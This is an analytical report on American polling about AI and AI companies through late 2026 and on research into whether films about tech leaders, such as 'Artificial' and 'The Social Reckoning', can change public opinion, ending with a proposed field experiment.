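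The trend also differs between polls. Pew's figures have been flat since 2023, but in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure of 55% was 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). So opinion probably worsened in the year before the films, but on Gallup's measure it only returned close to its 2023 level.

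The most alarming numbers depend the most on wording. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser may be right that this means most Americans believe there is such a risk, but people readily say they are somewhat concerned about many things a pollster raises. The Ipsos poll asked how high the risk of human extinction was, and 33% said high, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). That is still a large share of people to think this about a consumer product.

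By contrast, at least one poll that autumn showed views of AI improving. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% favorable to AI and 45% unfavorable at the start of October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Navigator is a progressive polling project with no obvious reason to flatter the industry. The change could be noise, but it does not fit the idea that a month of headlines about tech villains was turning people against AI.

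Americans are also unusually worried about AI by international standards. Concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked its question (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In Pew's 2025 international survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across countries and only 16% in South Korea.

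### Do people trust the companies?

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 59% of Americans in February 2026 had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. This is the question closest to the subject of "Artificial", and the results show no overall fall in trust in the two years before the film.

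Gallup asks a slightly different question, whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which covers banks and supermarkets as well as OpenAI. In May 2026, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some", down from 31% a year earlier but still slightly above 2023 and 2024. Trust has been low in both surveys since they began measuring it.

People may also view a company they know more favorably than its industry. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, cites a November 2025 poll by the Democratic analyst David Shor. The seven giant technology companies that investors call the Magnificent Seven, including Meta and Tesla, had an average net favorability (favorable minus unfavorable) of +34 points, while "Big Tech" scored −2. The numbers call for some caution because they come from a report by a group linked to the technology industry, which wants Democrats to attack it less. But the pattern is believable,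 because people who say "Big Tech" are usually complaining, while the companies' names also remind people of useful things such as a phone or a prompt delivery.

### Zuckerberg, Musk and the less famous Altman

At the start of 2025, Pew found that 25% of Americans viewed Mark Zuckerberg favorably and 67% unfavorably, with majorities in both parties disliking him. Elon Musk had 42% favorable and 54% unfavorable, and the parties split sharply over him. By July 2025, after Musk's months in Washington, a Gallup poll had him at 33% favorable and 61% unfavorable. Most Americans already viewed both men unfavorably more than a year before Aaron Sorkin's and Alex Gibney's films opened.

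There is much less polling on Altman. Many people who use ChatGPT probably couldn't name who runs OpenAI, and few connect AI with a company at all. Pew Research Center (2026) sorted people's own descriptions of AI into categories, and tech companies accounted for about 1%. "Artificial" may therefore introduce some of its audience to Altman, whereas almost everyone who watches a four-hour documentary about Musk will already have heard of him.

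### Rules, and who should write them

Support for regulation is broader than dislike of AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found that 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more. Roser left out such polls because YouGov's respondents sign up for its panel. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 86% in favor of independent safety standards for AI companies. In 2025, Gallup found majorities for government regulation and for testing by independent experts.

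Some of these people must like AI, since far fewer than 86% think it does harm. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and were optimistic about what it could do for science.

But they don't expect the government to do the job well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In October Ipsos (2026) asked half its sample which party they trusted more on AI: 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. AI had the highest share answering "neither" of the thirteen issues, which included corruption and the cost of living.

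### The parties changed places

Pew's flat totals hide a large change. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, and since then Democrats have become the more worried. (Each party here includes independents who lean towards it.)

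| Pew question | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| | 2026 | 49% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |

The obvious cause is the change of president. The Trump administration favors deregulation and rapid AI development, and several heads of AI companies have publicly associated with it. On 29 September 2026, ten days before "The Social Reckoning" opened, Zuckerberg and Musk stood beside Trump at the White House as he announced that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Each party's voters may now be judging AI companies partly by their political allies.

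Concern that AI might end humanity has split in the same way. It rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Views of the companies themselves may have moved even further. Citing the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, the Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about the same way in 2024, and that Democrats now have almost no favorable view of them. The claim about Democrats sounds exaggerated, because 35% of them said in the same poll that their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year.

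Age matters about as much as party, and young adults' opinions have been changing fastest. In Pew's surveys, 39% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about AI in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Gallup found that young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and May 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Jobs are a likely reason. Pew found that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% two years before.

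### Using AI without trusting it

More than a billion people around the world use AI, which suggests that the public has not rejected it. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the wording in between. About a quarter use one every day. Use of Altman's product, ChatGPT, rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while worry about AI stayed the same.

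Young people use AI the most and are also the most negative about it. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 65% of adults under 30 told Ipsos that AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Some of the public's distrust must come from people who don't use AI, since half of American adults don't use chatbots, but that doesn't explain the views of the young.

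A better explanation is that people judge AI's effects on themselves differently from its effects on society. In the Ipsos poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. Among Pew's respondents, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly found that Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers didn't think their own would disappear.

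These answers can be consistent. A student who lets ChatGPT write an essay saves an evening, and may reasonably think that everyone would be worse off if all students did it. Refusing to use it wouldn't stop the others, so the student has little reason to abstain.

Most uses also require very little trust. The most common use is searching for information, and a wrong answer about a recipe does little harm. In YouGov's spring survey, 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Some use is barely voluntary. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear without being requested, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work. Usage figures are good evidence that the products are useful, but much weaker evidence that people approve of the companies. Facebook, for example, has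 long been both used and disliked.

### AI in the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the first national election in which AI was a prominent issue. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

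*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports the best evidence for The Information's view, an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combines AI with data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI, and many voters blame data centers for their electricity bills. Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. Hashim's view seems more plausible, particularly because half the public trusted neither party on AI three weeks before the election, and it is difficult to vote on an issue if both candidates look equally bad on it.

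An earlier NBC poll shows that people can dislike something without voting against it. In March, 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, according to *Poll* (Smith, 2026). Of the topics NBC asked about, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular than AI, and the Democrats went on to win the election.

The campaign groups that want stricter rules did very well. Two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted eleven candidates between them, all of whom lost. Leading the Future, the main group on the industry's side, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These results may not reflect public opinion of the industry, because the groups favoring safety also spent more, $44.4 million against $27.9 million, and in a landslide almost any group on the winning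 side can appear to have caused the result.

The local ballot measures are stronger evidence because people voted on the issue itself. Gage counts 41 measures on data centers in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. That fits the Ipsos poll, in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers. But voters were deciding what to allow near their homes, and many might have voted the same way even if they trusted the people who run AI companies.

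### Before and after the films opened

Nearly all the distrust in these polls came before September 2026, when festivals began showing the films. The big jump in concern that Pew measured happened by 2023. Its measure of confidence in AI companies was as low in 2024 as in February 2026, and the recent fall in trust among young adults already appeared in Gallup's May survey. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18–21 September, when hardly anyone outside Venice and Telluride had seen any of the films.

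A few polls came later. Ipsos began its interviews on 9 October, the day "The Social Reckoning" opened, and finished before "You Can See Everything" reached ordinary cinemas. Shortly before the Ipsos poll, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew had found 63% in February. YouGov asked about AI's effects on society on 5 November. On 13 November, when three of the four films were out, it asked about the heads of major AI companies as a group, in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026).

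None of these polls separates people who saw a film from people who didn't, and no pollster appears to have published such a comparison. Without one, it is impossible to distinguish the effect of Sorkin's film from that of an election campaign in which candidates talked about AI every day. Any effect would also be hard to detect in a national poll, because so few people saw the three films in cinemas. Even if every viewer had changed their mind about AI, the national result would have moved by about two percentage points, which was the Ipsos poll's margin of error.

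## Can films like these change minds?

A film can change the opinions of people who watch it, usually by a modest amount and mostly on the subject of its story. Researchers measure this by showing a film to volunteers and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't shown the film. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on any of the autumn 2026 films about tech CEOs, or on any other feature film about an AI company, but there are dozens of experiments on films about other subjects.

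### How a story persuades

Narrative persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs or attitudes that comes from a story rather than an explicit argument. It begins with absorption in the story, which psychologists call "transportation" because, as *Empowering Stories* explains, the audience metaphorically travels to a different world, along with its attention, feelings and mental images.

Absorption matters because people normally resist persuasion. Someone listening to a speech against OpenAI knows what the speaker wants and starts thinking of objections. According to *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), an absorbed viewer is less likely to think of objections, partly because they don't notice that anyone is trying to persuade them. Attachment to a character lowers resistance further, since people tend to trust characters they feel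 close to. In "Artificial" that character is probably Sutskever, so viewers who like him may come to share his distrust of Altman.

How long a film's effect lasts is harder to predict. It may fade as other films and news crowd it out. It may fade faster than an argument's, because viewers who were enjoying the plot never thought hard about the issue. Or it may last longer, because people keep thinking about a story that moved them. Oschatz and Marker combined 14 experiments that compared a single story with a factual message, both immediately and after a delay. The stories had more effect on attitudes and intentions both times, so their effects don't seem to wear off unusually fast.

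Absorption is only part of the explanation. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments with personalised stories about policy risks, in which absorption predicted people's attitudes. But the personalised stories beat an ordinary one by more in the second experiment than in the first, and emotional engagement accounted for only about a fifth of that difference.

### How large is the effect?

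Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give similar answers. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, covered stories in general. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, covered only film, television and radio, with 77 experiments and 24,380 people. The table expresses both sets of results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. (Braddock and Dillard reported correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, converted here.)

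| What the story changed | Braddock and Dillard | Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.47 (only 5 studies) | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.28 would change a 50–50 split on some question to roughly 61–39 among those who saw the film, which would be a large shift for a political campaign. But much of the evidence comes from laboratories, where people have to sit and watch. In field experiments, which are closer to ordinary life, Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.11, or about 54–46, and the margin of error included zero.

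The research found no real difference in effect between films made to educate and films made to entertain, which suggests that Hollywood films can influence opinion too. Viewers tended to change their minds about the specific issues in the story, with few examples of broad changes in their values. A film about Altman is therefore more likely to change what viewers think of Altman than what they think of technology or capitalism.

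Whether a story persuades better than the same facts without one is less clear. In the direct comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues examined, stories were more persuasive by 0.23, but with so few studies the true difference could be zero. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies of health messages and found a correlation of 0.063, about a third of Braddock and Dillard's figure for attitudes. The correlation is lower at least partly because the comparison groups also received a message. Stories in audio or video had a significant effect, but printed ones did not.

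Some experiments find no effect. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed 37 people an episode of "The X-Files" and then asked them about real conspiracy theories. This group was no more inclined to believe the theories than 41 others who answered before watching. But with groups this small, the researchers could reliably have detected only an effect more than twice the usual size.

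### An insurance company as the villain

The closest parallel to this wave of films is an experiment with "The Rainmaker", a 1997 drama in which a greedy insurance company refuses to pay for a bone marrow transplant that could save a young man's life. *Moving Pictures?* (Adkins and Castle, 2013) randomly assigned 268 students to watch one of three films, after telling them that the study was about film ratings. "The Rainmaker" had a strong message about health care. "As Good as It Gets", in which a waitress struggles to get care for her son, had a subtle one, and the third film, about a 1960s rock band, had nothing to do with health care. The students answered the same questions two weeks before watching, immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

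In one question, participants rated their support for creating a new government agency to oversee insurers on a scale from 1 to 5. Average support among those who watched "The Rainmaker" rose from 3.09 to 3.52 and was still 3.39 two weeks later. It didn't rise among those who watched the film about the band. Republicans changed their minds as readily as Democrats, although health care was then the most prominent and divisive issue in American politics.

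But "The Rainmaker" had no effect on support for "government run healthcare". Adkins and Castle had predicted this, reasoning that people had heard the parties argue about that phrase for two years, while few had thought about an agency for insurers. If they are right, "Musk" is the least likely of the four films to change minds, because nearly everyone already has an opinion of its subject. "Artificial" has a better chance, because Altman is less famous and few people have considered who should be able to fire him.

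Their theory also gives a reason to expect less from this wave of films. The theory is that people lower their guard when they go to a film for entertainment and don't expect politics. "The Rainmaker" is a courtroom drama about an invented company, but someone who buys a ticket for "The Social Reckoning" already knows whom it is about and probably how it portrays him.

Films about real events can still have effects. Pautz (2015), in *Films can have a major influence on how people view government*, questioned 69 students before and after they watched either "Argo" or "Zero Dark Thirty", both about heroic CIA officers. Between a fifth and a quarter changed their answers to questions about government. On whether the country was heading in the right direction, 22% became more positive and only 2% more negative. The films probably had some effect, at least for an hour or two. Pautz had no comparison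 group, and some people answer differently when asked the same question twice, but such random changes would have gone in both directions about equally.

Pautz suspects that films have more influence when the good characters are easy to tell from the bad, and when the audience barely remembers the events. The first condition favours "The Social Reckoning", and the second favours "You Can See Everything", whose younger viewers may know little about Theranos. However, "You Can See Everything" makes its characters hard to judge.

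A film can make people angrier but less inclined to act. In 1995 the psychologists Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo published a study of people before and after they saw "JFK", Oliver Stone's 1991 film about a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy. Viewers' anger doubled, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Liberals and the Movies*. Yet they became much less inclined to vote or to give money to a political campaign, as Adkins and Castle note in their review of earlier research. A film that convinces people that powerful men have rigged everything may also convince them that trying to stop it is pointless.

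### Who buys a ticket?

Outside the laboratory, people choose which films they see, and those who already dislike a subject are more likely to pay to see a film that attacks it. Researchers call this self-selection. Because of it, viewers of "Musk" would probably think worse of Musk than other people do even if the film changed nobody's mind.

The best-known study of a film in ordinary cinemas has this problem. In 2004 Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans a week before the release of "The Day After Tomorrow", a disaster film in which global warming sets off a sudden ice age, and again three weeks after it. The second survey deliberately included extra people who had seen the film, according to the abstract of *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). In a later account, also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that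 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. The difference remained after he adjusted for people's politics and background, but such adjustments can't fully account for how interested they already were in the climate.

Even if "The Day After Tomorrow" caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by only about one point, because about 10% of Americans saw it. No film in the wave has had nearly as large an audience.

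Howell followed British viewers of "The Age of Stupid", a 2009 film set in a world that climate change has ruined. The people who chose to see it were already unusually worried about the climate. Their concern and motivation to act increased after the film, but the increase had worn off 10 to 14 weeks later. Adkins and Castle stopped measuring after two weeks, so the changes in opinion they found may also have faded.

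The same thing happened with more divisive films. Big Think describes studies of "Fahrenheit 9/11" and "The Passion of the Christ" that found that like-minded people went to see them and came out with their beliefs reinforced. Very few Republicans saw the first, and very few non-religious people saw the second. Robert Robins, a political scientist at Tulane University, similarly wrote that "JFK" and several television dramas change minds less than they "solidify and exaggerate beliefs and attitudes already held".

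Reinforcing existing views won't produce many new critics of AI companies, but it can still matter, because a person who vaguely distrusts OpenAI may behave differently from one who is furious with it. Of the films released so far, "You Can See Everything" had the best chance of reaching people who hadn't made up their minds, since many viewers went out of curiosity or because they liked Nathan Fielder. However, the film is about blood tests rather than AI.

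### Blake's doubts

In The Contrarian, Meredith Blake wondered whether anyone who didn't already despise Musk, Altman or Zuckerberg would go to see the season's films. Some people who do despise them won't go either; one of Blake's readers commented that they would never watch anything about Musk or "any of the stunted tech bros".

Blake's main argument is historical. Zuckerberg was worth about $4 billion when "The Social Network" came out and is now worth more than $200 billion. Rupert Murdoch has survived many hostile portrayals and is still influential at 95. "Citizen Kane" did William Randolph Hearst no harm in his lifetime. Blake makes an exception for Elizabeth Holmes, but the Wall Street Journal's reporting hastened her downfall years before anyone dramatized it.

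This is good evidence that films rarely ruin rich people, but not that they fail to change minds, because a fortune doesn't measure popularity. Zuckerberg became much richer during the years when most Americans came to dislike him. Meta earns its money from advertisers, who care how many people look at Instagram, not what those people think of Zuckerberg.

Blake also worries that audiences may come out admiring these men. She points out that most of the season's directors are white men over fifty, who may sympathize with a misunderstood visionary more than the publicity suggests. Research on persuasion supports her concern. Rahmani and colleagues describe a theory that appealing characters who thrive become models for the audience, and attachment to a character can help a villain as easily as a hero. "The Social Network" attracted people to start-ups in this way, and the Altman of "Artificial"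 may do the same.

### People who never see the film

A film can also influence people who haven't watched it, through news coverage, awards and politicians. This is the best reply to Blake, and to anyone who thinks the low ticket sales show that these films can't change minds.

A film can draw attention to an issue through news coverage, as "The Day After Tomorrow" did. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006) describes newspaper articles, television specials and websites on which Greenpeace, the Union of Concerned Scientists and others answered questions about the film's science. Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, tracked visits to six such websites and found that interest rose from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. That attention was brief, but an Oscar campaign can keep a film in the news for much longer. The one for "Artificial" would run into March, while a new Congress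 is deciding what to do about AI.

In 2023 President Biden saw a "Mission: Impossible" film in which an AI turns against everyone, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that it had given Biden more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October. Reed made clear that Biden was already concerned about AI, so the film can't be given much credit for the order.

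A British example is stronger. In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed "Mr Bates vs The Post Office", a fact-based drama about local postmasters whom the Post Office had prosecuted because its accounting software wrongly showed money missing. Journalists had been reporting the scandal since 2009. Within a week of the last episode the prime minister promised a law to overturn the convictions, and Parliament passed it in May. But that injustice had identifiable victims and an obvious remedy. "Artificial" has no such victims, and a legislator whom it made angry with Altman would have no obvious law to propose.

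In his commercial version of the reply, Zeitchik concedes that winning the public-relations war isn't the same as winning on Wall Street, but argues that AI companies need enormous numbers of customers to justify the money they have raised. He may be too hopeful, because people already use chatbots without trusting the companies that make them. A worse reputation may lead to stricter laws sooner than to fewer users.

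### Could the films backfire?

As Chow wrote in TIME, the films could hurt AI companies or "backfire spectacularly against Hollywood itself". The harm to AI companies would presumably come through customers, voters and lawmakers, as Zeitchik hopes. The films could backfire in at least three ways.

Audiences may notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Stories persuade partly by keeping people from thinking of objections, but articles about Hollywood taking revenge on Silicon Valley prompt readers to think of some, as did the "get angry" leaflets for "The Social Reckoning". Viewers who know that screenwriters fear for their jobs may also give less weight to what those writers say about AI.

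Exaggeration can discredit a warning. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) reports that before "The Day After Tomorrow" opened, many scientists feared a backlash while activists hoped for support. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a survey of British filmgoers, supported both expectations in part. It found that the film made viewers more worried about climate change but less inclined to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. Similarly, people may leave "Artificial" disliking Altman but thinking of dangerous AI as fiction.

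The third way, which may be the most likely, is financial. Technology companies could provide less of the money and tools that studios now rely on. The failure of "The Social Reckoning" has already given studios a reason to avoid the subject, whatever audiences thought of Zuckerberg afterwards.

### How to test "Artificial"

Published experiments offer only partial models for testing whether "Artificial" changes minds. *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* mentions several experiments on whether science fiction affects political attitudes or people's acceptance of new technology. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers asked people about AI, gave them a packet of articles to read and then asked again. They included one packet about severe risks from AI to check whether a single reading session could detectably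 shift opinions. The same before-and-after method would work with a film if the researchers also dealt with self-selection.

Researchers could recruit about 5,000 adults and tell them the study is about film-going. The first survey would have to be done by about 15 December, because interest in "The Day After Tomorrow" began to rise 10 days before it opened. It would ask what people think of Altman, OpenAI, AI companies in general, AI itself and independent safety rules, mixed in with questions about popcorn and ticket prices.

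Once the film is showing widely, each participant says whether they would rather see "Artificial" or another drama of similar length that has nothing to do with technology. Half then get a ticket to the film they prefer, and a coin toss decides for the other half. Rahmani and colleagues recommend this kind of design because it measures both who chooses a film and how it affects them. The coin toss sends some people to "Artificial" who would not have chosen it, and the researchers can compare them with equally reluctant people who saw the other drama.

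The coin toss would assign about 1,250 people to each film, enough to detect even the small average effect found in field experiments, but too few to estimate the effect on the reluctant viewers alone precisely. The tickets would cost about $60,000. Everyone would answer the questions again the next day, after two weeks and after three months, by which time the effect of "The Age of Stupid" had disappeared.

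If only people who already wanted to see "Artificial" changed their minds, Blake's doubts about who buys tickets would look justified. If reluctant viewers changed theirs too, the film could matter more once it reached streaming services and people watched it because it was available. If opinions of Altman fell while confidence in AI companies stayed the same, the film would have persuaded people only about him.
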